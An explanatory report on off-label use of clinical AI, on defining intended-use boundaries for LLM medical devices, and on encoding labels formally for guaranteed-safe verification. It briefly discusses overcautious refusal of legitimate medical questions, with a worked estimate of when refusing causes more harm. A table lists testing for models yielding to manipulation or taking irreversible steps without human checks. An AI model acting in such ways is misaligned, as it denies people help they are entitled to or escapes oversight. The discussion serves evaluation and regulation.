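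### How common is off-label use?

No reliable rate of off-label use exists for clinical AI. The FDA's letter did not include the number of providers or patients. EMJ's *Paediatric Radiology AI* describes a survey in which 16 of 18 paediatric radiology centres had adopted at least one AI tool. The most common use was estimating bone age, which is largely a paediatric task, so the survey does not show how many centres were using adult software.

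It is often unclear whether a use is off-label. Zapotoczny, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications*, found that the indications for 565 of 948 AI devices (59.6%) did not mention age. Only 42 devices had indications that specifically included ages 0 to 17, and none of those were in ophthalmology. Another 102 had indications for all ages or for adults and children in general, but none of these listed a registered clinical trial that could show whether children took part.

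A hospital could count some off-label patients by comparing the ages in its records with the label. It would be much harder to count how often doctors use the software in a different role, because its records look the same whether a doctor treats an alert as a prompt or as a diagnosis.

### Should clinicians do it?

Patients whom the label excludes may have no good alternative, and the Baltimore figures show how much they could lose under a ban. Suppose 120 of 1,000 young people with diabetes have retinopathy, about the same share as in the trial. If 22% of the 1,000 complete a referral, specialists see 220 people and find about 26 of the 120 cases.

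If all 1,000 take the IDx-DR test instead, the software flags about 285, including 103 of the 120 with the disease. In the trial, 64% of those flagged saw a specialist. At that rate, specialists would see about 182 people and find 66 cases. Off-label screening would therefore find more than twice as many cases with fewer specialist visits.

The calculation assumes that people with and without the disease are equally likely to attend. It also leaves out the harm of false reassurance. About 17 young people with retinopathy would receive a negative result, and some of them might otherwise have arranged an examination.

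Off-label use can also produce evidence for a wider label. Zapotoczny and colleagues identified seven companies that applied to add children to labels that covered adults or did not mention age. But use produces evidence only if someone checks the results. Ophthalmologists at Cincinnati Children's no longer reread the images, so routine screening there will reveal few of the cases the software misses.

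The main argument against off-label use is that performance may be unknown, and the software may not alert clinicians when it performs poorly. In the Baltimore trial, IDx-DR's image-quality check accepted photographs from all 81 participants, although specificity was about 12 percentage points lower than in adults. The check can reject a blurred photograph, but it does not test whether the patient resembles those in the adult trial.

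A hospital can reduce the risk of off-label use by running the software on its own stored images and having specialists check the answers. On-label use does not guarantee that anyone has done a similar check. Laborie and colleagues cite a 2024 count of 149 AI devices labelled for children, which probably included many labelled for all ages. Only 28 had validation data known to include children, and manufacturers had validated 22 on adults alone. An off-label use with a good local study can therefore have stronger support than an on-label use without one.

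The European Society of Thoracic Imaging takes a stricter view in its guide, *Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging*. The guide rejects using software for off-label tasks, or as the first reader of a scan if the developer designed it as a second reader, to check a human's work.

This strict rule is more convincing when clinicians change the software's role than when they use it on patients outside the label. A specialist can review a child's images, as in Baltimore, and catch the software's mistakes, but a doctor who treats a triage alert as a diagnosis may skip the human reading that would have caught them.

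The MHRA warns that clinicians or their employers could face claims for damages if off-label use injures a patient. *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* reports a suggestion that liability for AI in the United States will resemble liability for other approved devices, including when the use is off-label. Doctors who receive an unusual AI recommendation may face greater liability than doctors who receive no AI advice. Kim notes a worry that fear of being sued could lead doctors to follow the software over their own judgement.

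Manufacturers can be liable too. Davis discusses *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical*, in which a surgeon used a surgical robot to remove an obese patient's prostate, although the manual warned against doing so in such patients. The patient suffered serious complications and died four years later. In 2017, Washington State's Supreme Court ruled that the manufacturer had a duty to warn the hospital as well as the surgeon. A similar duty could matter for AI, because hospitals often choose and install the software that doctors use.

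### Is it like prescribing a drug off-label?

Doctors often prescribe drugs off-label. *Automated Detection of Off-Label Drug Use* (Jung, LePendu and colleagues, 2014) cites estimates that 21% of prescriptions are off-label and that only 27% of those have evidence of safety and efficacy. It might seem inconsistent to tolerate this but object to off-label use of software.

A drug's mechanism may carry over to a patient outside its label. An antibiotic that kills a bacterium in adults will probably also kill it in a child, although the child may need a different dose. A correlation that software has learned may not carry over, because it could depend on the size of adult organs or on a particular scanner.

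However, drugs can also have effects that their mechanism does not predict. Kim's example is Adderall, a stimulant approved for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. Testing showed that it reduced appetite, and one doctor prescribed it to about 800 children for weight loss. Kim considers it a more important difference that drugs must go through clinical trials, which establish safe doses and so limit the danger of off-label use. Many AI devices reach the market without comparable testing.

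Kim builds on a distinction that Krishnamoorthy, Sjoding and Wiens drew in 2024 between empirical and mechanistic evaluation. An empirical evaluation tests the software on enough off-label cases to measure its performance. A mechanistic evaluation compares the off-label use with the approved one and requires understanding how the software reaches its answers. Mechanistic evaluation works for a catheter because doctors can compare its diameter and flow rate with the vein they want to use. Kim argues that AI systems whose workings people cannot interpret need empirical evaluation, as drugs do.

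IDx-DR falls somewhere in between, because it looks for particular lesions. Its developers' argument about ancestry, if extended to age, correctly predicts that the software finds disease in teenagers about as well as in adults. But knowing how the software detects disease was a poor guide to false alarms, because specificity depends on what healthy retinas look like, and they look different in young people.

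Software is also much easier to test than a drug. Every dataset in the review by Laborie and colleagues was retrospective, so researchers could measure how the programs performed without exposing children to new risks. This leaves less excuse for using software off-label with no evidence. But tests on stored scans cannot show how doctors will act on the output, so Kim also calls for trials in clinical practice.

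Another difference is that a doctor chooses a drug for one patient, while a hospital may run triage software automatically on every scan. Laborie and colleagues recount a 2022 warning from American radiologists that triage tools trained on adults could rank important findings in children too low. A child's scan could then wait behind less urgent adult scans even though no clinician decided to use the software off-label.

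### Proposals for ethics and law

In an ethical analysis of off-label imaging AI, Whitney and colleagues compare three models of responsibility and favour a collective, forward-looking one. Under this model, developers, hospitals, clinicians and patients work together to prevent harm instead of assigning blame afterwards. In a children's diabetes clinic, for example, the developer might share its results by age, the hospital might have a specialist check a sample of images, and the doctor might tell the family that the use is off-label.

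Sharing responsibility makes sense because no single party has all the information, but it could conflict with the rules on promotion. In Australia, a developer that volunteered its results in children might be advertising illegally, so the clinician would have to ask for them first. Sharing responsibility also does not settle who should compensate an injured patient.

Davis proposes replacing the FDA's non-binding guidance with binding rules. The FDA would work with the Federal Trade Commission (the US consumer protection agency), and state regulation would fill the remaining gaps. Involving the states makes sense because they already oversee doctors, but their rules could differ, creating the patchwork Davis warns against.

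Kim sets out three options: reforming device regulation step by step, regulating medical AI as a drug, or creating a new centre for it within the FDA. Regulating AI as a drug would probably lead to more trials, but it would not by itself fill the gap in evidence on off-label use. Trials are already mandatory for drugs, but most off-label prescriptions still lack good evidence, according to estimates Jung and colleagues cite. A trial in adults would not measure how well software works in children, whichever part of the FDA required it.

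Smaller changes to labels would address that gap more directly. The American College of Radiology's *AI Was Not Designed for Pediatric Patients* recommends something like a nutrition label, showing the ages of the patients whose data developers used to build and test each tool. Zapotoczny and colleagues want the FDA to standardise how labels state age. When a label covers all ages, they want the FDA to require or strongly encourage manufacturers to report performance in children, or at least to justify leaving it out. Clinicians could then tell whether a label covers a given child, which the indications for most AI devices do not currently make clear.

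## Where does the boundary lie for a general-purpose language model?

Diagnostic software such as IDx-DR takes one kind of input and gives one of a few possible outputs. A large language model (LLM), a program that learns from huge amounts of text to write replies, accepts almost any input and can give almost any answer. The label of a device that uses an LLM can still name a purpose and a group of patients, but the model will often answer questions outside both. The boundary therefore depends on which functions the manufacturer offers and how reliably it can stop the model from performing others.

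### Why the boundary is hard to state

IDx-DR cannot advise on a rash, because it has no way to receive the question. By contrast, nobody can list the possible inputs to an LLM in advance. The same question about a headache might come from a student, a pregnant woman or the parent of a feverish baby, and the model may not be able to tell which. A label that excludes pregnancy is therefore hard to apply to someone who hasn't mentioned being pregnant.

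One conversation can contain several medical tasks. Suppose a patient asks what a blood test measures, then whether her result is normal, then whether to change the dose of a drug. Explaining the test is safe for nearly everyone, but safe advice on the dose depends on her weight, kidney function and other medicines. Each task has its own set of patients for whom the risk is acceptable, but she uses the same product for all three.

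The FDA has recognised for some time that it is difficult to define a product's intended use when its inputs and outputs are open-ended, and lists this difficulty in its slides on generative AI (models that produce new text, images or other content). MedTech Dive adds that this open-endedness also makes it harder to track whether performance is getting worse.

A general-purpose model's replies depend on its training, its instructions and the user's message, so the manufacturer's intent does not determine what it will answer. The Norwegian Directorate of Health gives the example of a tool for summarising consultations that inserts a false diagnosis nobody discussed. A doctor who followed that tool's label exactly would still receive an output that the label does not cover. This differs from ordinary off-label use, in which the clinician chooses to depart from the label.

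### Two products at the AI Airlock

The AI Airlock is the MHRA's regulatory sandbox, where the agency works through difficult questions using real products. In February 2026, it held a workshop on intended purpose with patient representatives and people from industry, the health service, regulation and universities. They discussed only products that use LLMs. The MHRA describes the resulting report as an overview of the workshop's findings, not its policy, so the conclusions are the participants' views.

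The first product was TORTUS, the note-drafting tool that its maker has declared a low-risk device. It transcribes a consultation, extracts the clinically relevant information and arranges it into notes and letters. The participants tried to identify when this stops being documentation and becomes support for a diagnosis or clinical decision, which would probably put the tool in a higher risk class.

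The line is hard to draw because choosing what is relevant takes some medical judgement. If a patient mentions chest pain on exertion and the tool leaves it out, the next doctor may make a different decision. The participants noted that the risk depends on what a summary contains, since an error about an allergy could matter more than other errors. They also thought that connecting TORTUS more closely to patients' electronic records could make its errors more severe.

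Another concern was that clinicians may stop checking the notes as the tool becomes more accurate. Suppose a tool makes a serious error in 1% of notes, and clinicians check every note and catch 90% of the errors. One note in 1,000 then still has a serious error. If a better version halves the error rate but clinicians check only half the notes, 2.75 in 1,000 still have one. The improved tool would leave nearly three times as many serious errors in patients' records, with no change to its label.

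The second product was Nu, an LLM health coach from the digital healthcare provider Numan. Numan presents Nu as a wellness tool, not a medical device, but plans to have it explain customers' own blood test results. The participants considered the use of personal patient data a key factor. They thought Nu might approach the boundary when it began to interpret an individual's results, or when Numan claimed that Nu could manage, diagnose or treat a condition.

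Who the patients are can also affect whether a product counts as a device. The participants saw a recommendation to walk 10,000 steps a day as lifestyle advice for most people, but felt it could be medical advice for someone taking obesity medication. A manufacturer that has not decided who its users are may therefore not know whether device law applies to its product.

The participants' views on wording are less convincing. They felt that "You have this disease" would probably make a product a device, while "You may have this disease" would not, because it leaves the decision to the user. But the MHRA report explains that an indicative diagnosis may be enough to count as direct diagnosis when the product is used by the public. An LLM can also phrase the same answer differently each time, so a rule based on wording could classify the same product differently for two customers with identical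 blood test results.

### Disclaimers and guardrails

The participants thought simple disclaimers, such as "Not a substitute for a doctor's advice", offered weak protection. They wanted regulators to look at what a product actually does and the risks it creates. Their view of disclaimers is consistent with ISO's ranking of risk controls, which puts information for users last. A disclaimer does not change the answer, and a worried user may act on it anyway.

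They preferred guardrails, which are technical limits on what the software will do. A manufacturer could restrict replies to a list of approved uses, disable diagnostic answers in a non-clinical tool, or tell users to seek professional help when they describe something dangerous.

A guardrail can fail by letting through a request it should block or by blocking one it should allow. Suppose a health coach has 100,000 conversations a month, and 5,000 include a request outside its label. A guardrail that stops 98% of those requests still lets 100 through. If it also wrongly blocks 3% of the other conversations, users don't get help that the label allows in 2,850 conversations. A stricter guardrail would usually let through fewer requests outside the label but wrongly block more conversations.

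Another option is to keep the LLM away from the medical decision. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes UpDoc, a product the FDA cleared in December 2025, as a conversational system that follows a fixed protocol underneath. The manufacturer of such a product can state the protocol's boundary much as it would for older software. This design may explain why MedTech Dive reported that no device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way, although Innolitics counts UpDoc as a cleared LLM function.

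The workshop participants worried that strict guardrails could make regulated products less attractive. Patients who cannot get an answer from a regulated tool may ask a general-purpose chatbot without those limits. The participants therefore strongly recommended that unregulated LLMs stop giving medical advice.

Whether a refusal protects patients depends on what they do next. Suppose 1,000 people each ask a health coach a question outside its label, and 2% of its answers would be harmful. Answering them all would produce 20 harmful answers. Suppose that if the coach refuses, 60% of them ask a general chatbot whose answers are harmful 5% of the time, and the rest come to no harm. Refusing would then lead to 30 harmful answers. At these error rates, refusing is safer only if fewer than 40% of users turn to the chatbot.

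The workshop report has no figures for any of these quantities, so the worry is plausible but untested. The proposed ban would also have drawbacks, since some people who use general chatbots for medical advice have no easy access to a doctor.

### The FDA's two axes of risk

The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* is a discussion paper from August 2026 on how the agency should handle these products. It is not guidance, and it does not address whether the FDA already has legal authority for the approaches it discusses.

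According to Innolitics, the paper places each function on two axes. The first is what the function does. Functions at the low end give information that does not direct the user to act, such as a heart disease risk score. Functions at the next level give information that directs an action, such as telling someone to seek emergency care. Functions above that act under a clinician's supervision, and those at the top act alone.

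The second axis is the consequence of relying on a wrong output, from limited to severe. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low, while advising someone with chest pain on whether to go to hospital ranks high, even though the software only provides information. Among functions the software performs autonomously, prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed streptococcal infection ranks lower than ordering clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

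The FDA would judge how directive an answer is by its substance, so adding "talk to your doctor" would not make it count as less directive. It would also assess realistic conversations from start to finish, because one that begins with general information can end with instructions. Sending everyone to hospital would count as a harm, as would failing to send someone who needs to go.

*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) compares the axes to the probability and severity of harm in ISO 14971. The match is only partial. Nobody checks a function that acts alone, so its errors are more likely to cause harm, and that likelihood corresponds to *P*₂ in the ISO guidance. But neither axis measures *P*₁, the probability that an error happens. *P*₁ depends on the patients and the questions they ask, so a function's place on the grid cannot show that its risk is acceptable.

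The discussion paper also doesn't settle the questions that TORTUS and Numan raised. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's analysis, points out that the discussion paper does not explain which functions are medical devices. It is also unclear how the grid corresponds to the existing risk classes.

### Testing software like a doctor

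According to Digital Health Insights, the FDA warns in its paper that evaluation methods for software with "bounded inputs and fixed outputs" may not suit generative AI. Medical schools and licensing boards have a similar problem, because they cannot test doctors on every case they might see. Instead, they test a sample of knowledge and skills, supervise doctors in practice and keep checking them afterwards. The FDA is considering a "competency-based" approach patterned on this process.

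The first stage is benchmarking, or running the software on a large set of standard test cases without involving patients. Innolitics lists the ten abilities the paper proposes to test, and manufacturers would choose among them based on the device's intended use and risk.

| Group | Abilities | Examples of what a test would look for |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising emergencies; staying within scope; expressing uncertainty and deferring to clinicians | False reassurance; giving in to manipulation; refusing legitimate questions |
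| Clinical proficiency | Medical knowledge; gathering information; calculation; communication | Missed drug interactions; settling on a diagnosis too early; wrong doses |
| Generalisability | Consistency; performance across patient groups | Different answers to a reworded question; worse results for some dialects |
| Acting on its own | Planning and using other software | Taking an irreversible step without a human check |

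The second stage, clinical confirmation, tests the software in more realistic conditions. A manufacturer could run it on past patients' questions, or on live ones while hiding its answers from staff. The manufacturer could also have actors play patients, ask clinicians to judge how the software handles real cases, or run a prospective study. The FDA suggests that not every device would need a prospective study.

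Both stages would test the finished device as patients or clinicians will use it, not the underlying model alone. The manufacturer's instructions, guardrails and connections to other software can all change the answers, so an LLM's score on a medical exam is weak evidence about a product that contains it, and two products that use the same model could have quite different boundaries.

The paper is less clear about what counts as passing. Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) quotes it as suggesting a comparison with a panel of qualified clinicians or with "a median clinician in practice". These standards can differ a lot, because a panel can correct mistakes that a typical doctor would make alone. Lenz objects that the paper does not discuss how manufacturers should set the design requirements that acceptance criteria are based on, and argues that this question should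 come first.

### Less certainty before sale, more monitoring after

The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty about a device's benefits and risks before it goes on sale, if the manufacturer monitors it more closely afterwards. The manufacturer could repeat the benchmarks regularly, have independent clinicians review a sample of real conversations, and watch for declining performance.

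Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies bring such devices to market, strongly supports this trade. It argues that a study before sale tests one version on one population, while monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. Innolitics has a commercial interest in lighter requirements, but its argument has some force for LLMs, because a manufacturer cannot know exactly what people will ask before they use the product.

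Monitoring is a poor way to find rare, serious errors quickly. Suppose a device has 10,000 conversations a month and makes a serious error in one of every 500, or 20 a month. If clinicians review 200 random conversations, they have a 67% chance of seeing none of them. They would have to review about 1,500 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one error. Reviewing conversations that look risky would be more efficient, but it requires some way to recognise them.

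The trade also exposes patients to errors that a study might have found first, so it is easier to justify for a tool that explains medical terms than for one that adjusts insulin. Lenz notes that earlier FDA guidance allowed later data to resolve some questions about effectiveness, but that the agency has been reluctant to accept this in practice.

### What the responses asked for

The discussion paper drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*, and the advice varied widely.

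Groups representing healthcare providers want technology companies to be responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI medical devices. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports their argument that the makers are best equipped to evaluate these devices. This is reasonable for the model's general abilities, which a small clinic could hardly test. But the clinic may know more than the maker about its patients and how its staff use the tool.

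In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two axes in principle but wants objective criteria for placing a device on them, because two manufacturers might otherwise describe similar products differently. It also warns that sharp divisions between categories would encourage companies to design products around the categories rather than the actual risk.

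The U.S. Chamber of Commerce also disagrees with the FDA about tools for patients. The FDA paper suggests that errors in these tools may have worse consequences because patients cannot check the answers. The Chamber argues that the risk depends on what happens between the tool's answer and the patient's action. Information that a patient will discuss at a later appointment is less risky than a recommendation to change a medicine immediately. The distinction is sound, but it relies on patients waiting for the appointment.

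Some lawyers question whether the FDA has authority over devices that can do a doctor's job, according to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*. A test modelled on medical licensing does not fit neatly under either the FDA's powers over devices or the states' powers over doctors.

Parts of this disagreement predate the paper. *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reported that after an FDA advisory meeting in November 2024, the industry group AdvaMed argued that the agency's existing powers were sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wanted new pathways. Healthcare Dive found that in a separate consultation on monitoring AI devices, patients called for stronger reporting and device companies opposed new requirements.

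According to *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026), the FDA was still planning to develop a policy in early November 2026. That could take a while. Covington recalls that the FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and that the main guidance followed years later. Until the FDA has a policy, manufacturers have to describe LLM products under rules written for narrower devices.

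### A label for each function, or a general test of competence?

One answer is to give each function its own labelled population. A product might have one label for explaining blood tests to adults and another for adjusting insulin in adults with type 2 diabetes. The Chamber's position is close to this, since it wants manufacturers to test specific tasks under defined conditions of use and objects to claims of general "competency".

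The main difficulty is the amount of testing required. Suppose an assistant performs 20 tasks and its maker distinguishes ten groups of patients, which gives 200 combinations. If the assistant is right about 90% of the time, measuring its accuracy to within 5 percentage points takes about 138 cases per combination, or nearly 28,000 in total. Automated benchmarks could handle that many. But showing with 95% confidence that serious errors occur in fewer than one case in 1,000 would take about 3,000 cases without such an error per combination, or 600,000 overall.

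The manufacturer could reduce that number by combining groups when there is good reason to expect similar results, and by testing most heavily where errors would do the most harm. It would also need evidence that the product stays within its listed functions during long conversations and when users try to make it go beyond them. Without that evidence, separate labels would describe only what the manufacturer intends the product to do.

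The opposite view is that broad competence can replace a narrow label. A medical licence does not list the patients a doctor may treat, so it might seem unnecessary to restrict a device to particular cases if it performs as well as a good doctor across a wide range of them. The FDA paper does not go this far, and still calls for testing each device for its intended use and checking whether it stays within scope.

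This view is right only if performance on tested tasks predicts performance on untested ones. An average score cannot establish that. A model that scores 99% on nine tasks and 59% on a tenth averages 95%, the same as a model that scores about 95% on all ten. If half of a clinic's questions involve the weak task and the rest involve the other nine, the first model's accuracy there falls to 79%. A competence score is an average over a mix of questions, so it may not hold at a new clinic, for the same reasons that a diagnostic program's sensitivity may not.

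The formula for predicting performance at a new hospital also works for a new task, if the tested tasks resemble a random sample of those users will bring. With ten tasks, an average of 95% and a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, accuracy on the next task would probably be between 93% and 97%. For the model with one weak task, the standard deviation is about 12.6 points, and the lower end of the range falls to 65%. (The formula is only a rough guide for scores as lopsided as these.)

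Showing broad competence would therefore require evidence from whole tasks and patient groups that the developers did not use to build or adjust the product. The scores would have to be consistently high, not just high on average. A comparison with a median clinician would also have to specify which clinicians and which patients, so the test would define a population even if the label did not. For example, a typical family doctor and a typical kidney specialist would give different answers about a patient on dialysis.

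The comparison with doctors also depends on their knowing when to refer a patient to someone else. A device with a broad label would need the same ability, and its maker would have to show that it defers on the cases it would otherwise get wrong. A high score on medical questions does not show this, because a model can answer most questions correctly and still be overconfident in its wrong answers.

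Separate labels are better for functions whose errors could cause severe harm, because a general score could hide a dangerous weakness in one of them. A label based on broad competence is more plausible for low-risk information, where testing every group separately would add little. An assistant could then have a broad label for explaining what a blood test measures and a narrow one for changing an insulin dose, provided its maker can show that it does not give dosing advice to patients who only asked about the test.

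## How could a formal world model encode the boundary?

Manufacturers write labels for people, who can fill the gaps with common sense. A program that has to prove something about a device needs the boundary as a mathematical condition that gives an answer for every patient, even if the answer is "unknown". For software such as IDx-DR, this condition is fairly easy to write, but it is much harder to describe what will happen to the patients who meet it.

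### Guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) gave the name "guaranteed safe AI" to approaches that combine a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. They argue that testing alone cannot give high confidence in a safety-critical system, because testers may miss a failure and conditions of use can drift from the test conditions. They propose writing down the assumptions about the world, then proving a limit on how often the system will do harm if those assumptions hold.

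In symbols, the verifier has to show that the probability of harm stays within the limit that the specification sets, in every world the model allows:

*P*_w(harm) ≤ *e* for every *w* in *W*

Here *w* is one possible description of the world, *W* is the set of descriptions the developers consider possible, and *e* is the highest acceptable probability of harm. The guarantee covers only the descriptions in *W*. If a real clinic matches none of them, the proof is still valid but does not apply to that clinic.

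A screening example shows how much depends on facts outside the software. Suppose "harm" means that a person with retinopathy gets a negative result and has no other eye examination in the following year. The probability of harm per person tested is

*p* × (1 − *s*) × *r*

where *p* is the prevalence, *s* is the sensitivity and *r* is the share of people with a missed case who have no other examination. With a prevalence of 24%, a sensitivity of 87% and an *r* of 50%, about 1.6% of the people tested come to harm, which meets a limit of 2%. At a clinic where *r* is 80%, the figure is 2.5% and the guarantee fails, even if the software and the disease are exactly the same.

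Without a world model, a verifier can only check how outputs relate to inputs, such as whether the software rejects every image below a certain brightness. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide, from learned black-box simulators, through causal models that human experts have fully audited, to models formally verified as sound simplifications of the laws of physics. An expert-audited causal model is probably the most a clinic could hope for.

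Their own medical example omits the boundary. It describes an agent that diagnoses disease and recommends treatment, with a world model of the human body and of environmental causes of illness. The specification requires precise diagnoses and effective treatments, but the example does not define a patient population or set a limit on harm.

Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, distinguishes system requirements, which describe what a system should achieve, from safety requirements, which limit the harm it may do, including when it works as intended. Precise diagnosis is a system requirement, while a limit on missed cases that go untreated would be a safety requirement.

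### The label as the assumption in a contract

Engineers who build large systems from parts often give each part an assume-guarantee contract. It consists of an assumption *A* about the part's surroundings and a guarantee *G* about its behaviour. The part satisfies the contract if

*A* ⇒ *G*

which means that *G* holds whenever *A* does. An infusion pump, for example, might guarantee a certain flow rate as long as the battery voltage stays within a stated range.

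For a medical device, *A* is the label and *G* is the limit on harm. The contract does not constrain the device where *A* is false. A retinal program that gave random answers for pregnant patients would still satisfy a contract based on the American label for IDx-DR, because that label excludes pregnancy.

Safety engineers already make claims of this form. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives the example of a claim that a system is safe when authorised employees use it with text from internal sources. It calls this a constrained claim because the justification is valid only within those limits.

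A manufacturer can make any contract easier to satisfy by strengthening its assumption, such as by narrowing the label. If no patient meets the label, every device satisfies the contract. The proof would be correct but worthless, so someone still has to judge whether the label covers enough patients for the device to be useful.

Contracts also let us compare labels precisely. The European boundary for IDx-DR is wider than the American one in every field where they differ. If the software met the same guarantee for each individual patient on the European label, it would also meet it for each patient on the American one.

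This does not work for averages. Suppose half of the European patients also fall inside the American boundary and have a harm rate of 0.15%, while the other half have a rate of 0.05%. The European average is 0.1%, so a promise that the average harm rate will not exceed 0.1% holds in Europe but fails for the American population.

A second, more limited contract can cover everyone else. It might state that the software gives no result and recommends a referral for anyone not shown to meet the label. Dalrymple and colleagues use this structure in their example of a self-driving car, which must follow a full set of rules in specified scenarios and a smaller core set elsewhere. The second contract depends on the system recognising which patients fall outside the label.

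### One patient or a whole clinic?

Most of a label consists of patient-level conditions, which staff can check one person at a time. A performance claim also needs a population-level condition, which restricts the mix of patients by requiring the clinic's patient distribution to belong to a stated set of distributions.

In the earlier example, a program that detects 95% of typical cases and 70% of atypical ones meets the promised sensitivity of 85% only if at most 40% of cases are atypical. This condition depends on the mix of patients rather than on any single patient, so a hospital that sees too many atypical patients violates it even if the label covers each of them.

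The same program could carry a guarantee about harm. Suppose the manufacturer assumes that the prevalence is at most 25%, that at most 40% of cases are atypical, and that at most half of the people with a missed case go without another examination. Harm rises with each of these quantities, so the verifier only has to check the worst combination:

0.25 × 0.15 × 0.50 = 1.9%

Every clinic that meets the three assumptions therefore stays under a 2% limit. The proof is a single line of arithmetic. It is harder to establish that the program detects 95% of one type of case and 70% of the other, and that a given clinic meets the assumptions.

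A set of distributions expresses what economists call Knightian uncertainty, in which people can list the possibilities but cannot say how likely each is. Under Bayesian uncertainty, they assign a probability to each possibility. Dalrymple and colleagues want world models to handle both.

The choice affects the guarantee patients get. Suppose the share of atypical cases varies evenly between 0% and 50% across hospitals. The average sensitivity is then 88.75%, so a Bayesian guarantee of "at least 85% on average" holds, even though sensitivity is below 85% at one hospital in five. A guarantee that covers every hospital in the set could be no higher than 82.5%, the sensitivity at the worst hospital.

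A manufacturer could avoid population-level conditions by making the promise separately for each type of patient. If the harm rate is at most *e* for every type of patient on the label, the average is at most *e* for any mix of them. But the manufacturer in this example could then promise only 70% sensitivity.

### Writing the retinopathy label as a formula

A predicate is a function that takes a description of something and returns true or false. For the American label of IDx-DR, the main patient-level predicate would be

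*L* = (age ≥ 22) and (has diabetes) and (no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy) and (no vision loss, blurring or floaters) and (not pregnant) and (camera is the Topcon NW400) and (setting is primary care) and (user is a healthcare provider)

Formulas for other labels would need different fields. *How AI should be used in radiology* checked the intended-use statements of commercial products for six items drawn from international standards, namely the medical indication, body part, patient population, user, environment and operating principle. If a statement lacks one of these, whoever writes the formula has to guess what the manufacturer meant.

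Some words also need sharper definitions. The European version of the IDx-DR label excludes people with "persistent" vision loss, but to apply that exclusion a computer needs either a number of days or a clinician's judgement in a form it can read.

The predicate needs a third value, "unknown", besides true and false, because medical records are incomplete. If its conditions are joined by "and", the predicate is false when any condition is false, even if others are unknown. It is true when every condition is true, and unknown otherwise.

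| Patient | What the record contains | Value of *L* |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 54 | Every condition met | True |
| Aged 19 | Nothing about symptoms | False |
| Aged 54 | Nothing about symptoms; everything else met | Unknown |
| Woman aged 31 | Nothing about pregnancy; everything else met | Unknown |

The formula can sometimes fill in a blank from the rest of the record. For example, a man's record usually has no entry for pregnancy, but the formula can infer the answer from his sex. An empty list of eye diseases is harder to interpret, because it could mean that a doctor looked and found none or that nobody has ever asked. Some systems treat whatever is absent from the record as false, which database designers call the closed-world assumption. That assumption is convenient for billing but risky for a safety boundary, because it treats a patient who was never asked about eye disease as not having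 it.

Even when each item is usually recorded, many people will be missing at least one. Suppose 1,050 people come for screening, of whom 950 meet the label and 100 do not. Among those who meet it, the record shows whether they have had retinopathy for 85%, whether they have symptoms for 70% and whether they are pregnant for 80%, and everything else is always recorded. If the gaps are independent, the predicate is true for only 0.85 × 0.70 × 0.80 = 48% of them, or about 452 people. Suppose also that the record shows the disqualifying fact for half of the 100 who do not meet the label.

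| Policy | People admitted | Admitted but outside the label | Turned away but inside the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit only "true" | 452 | 0 | 498 |
| Admit "true" and "unknown" | 1,000 | 50 | 0 |

The cautious policy turns away more than half of the people the label covers, while the lenient policy admits 50 people the label excludes. Staff can do better than either policy by asking the missing questions. If they asked everyone about symptoms and pregnancy, only information about earlier diagnoses would still be missing, and the cautious policy would admit about 808 of the 950.

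The zero in the first row also depends on the records being right, because the predicate checks only the record. If another clinic diagnosed retinopathy but the patient told this clinic that nobody had, the predicate returns "true" for someone outside the label.

For a language model that learns about the patient only from the conversation, most fields start as unknown.

*The Missing Layer* (2026) gives an example of a machine-readable specification for a language-model system that answers clinicians' questions and may suggest doses. Every dosing recommendation must cite an approved pharmacology source, and the system must first check the patient's allergies and current medicines for known contraindications. A computer can enforce both rules, but the check would miss an unrecorded allergy, and a correctly cited dose can still be wrong for the patient.

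### How much harm do misplaced patients add?

Suppose a device has a promised harm rate of at most *e* for patients inside the boundary, and a rate of *h* for those outside it. Let *q* be the share of admitted patients who are really outside. The admitted patients divide into these two groups, so the overall harm rate is the average of the two rates, weighted by the size of each group:

overall harm rate ≤ (1 − *q*)*e* + *qh*

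Take a promised rate of 0.1%, an outside rate of 5%, and the 5% of misplaced patients that the lenient policy admitted. The bound is then

0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 5% = 0.345%

The true rate of harm could be about three and a half times the promised rate, even though the device meets the promised rate for every patient on the label. The 5% of patients wrongly counted as within the label would account for 72% of the harm.

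Improving the device for patients inside the boundary would lower the bound only slightly. Halving *e* lowers it from 0.345% to about 0.30%, while halving *q* lowers it to about 0.22%. In this example, a manufacturer with limited money should spend it on better checks on who is admitted.

The formula can also show how good those checks need to be. To keep the overall rate below a target *t*, the share of misplaced patients must satisfy

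*q* ≤ (*t* − *e*) / (*h* − *e*)

If the target is 0.2%, *q* can be at most about 2%. *h* is often unknown because nobody has tested the device on people outside the label. A cautious verifier would then have to set *h* to 100%, and *q* could be at most about 0.1%.

The value of *q* depends on who comes for screening as well as on the quality of the check, which is a property of the software and the records. In the example, about one in ten of the people who came for screening were outside the label, and the check caught half of them. At a clinic where three in ten people are outside the label, the same check would let through 15 of them for every 70 people inside it, so *q* would be about 18% and the bound nearly 1%.

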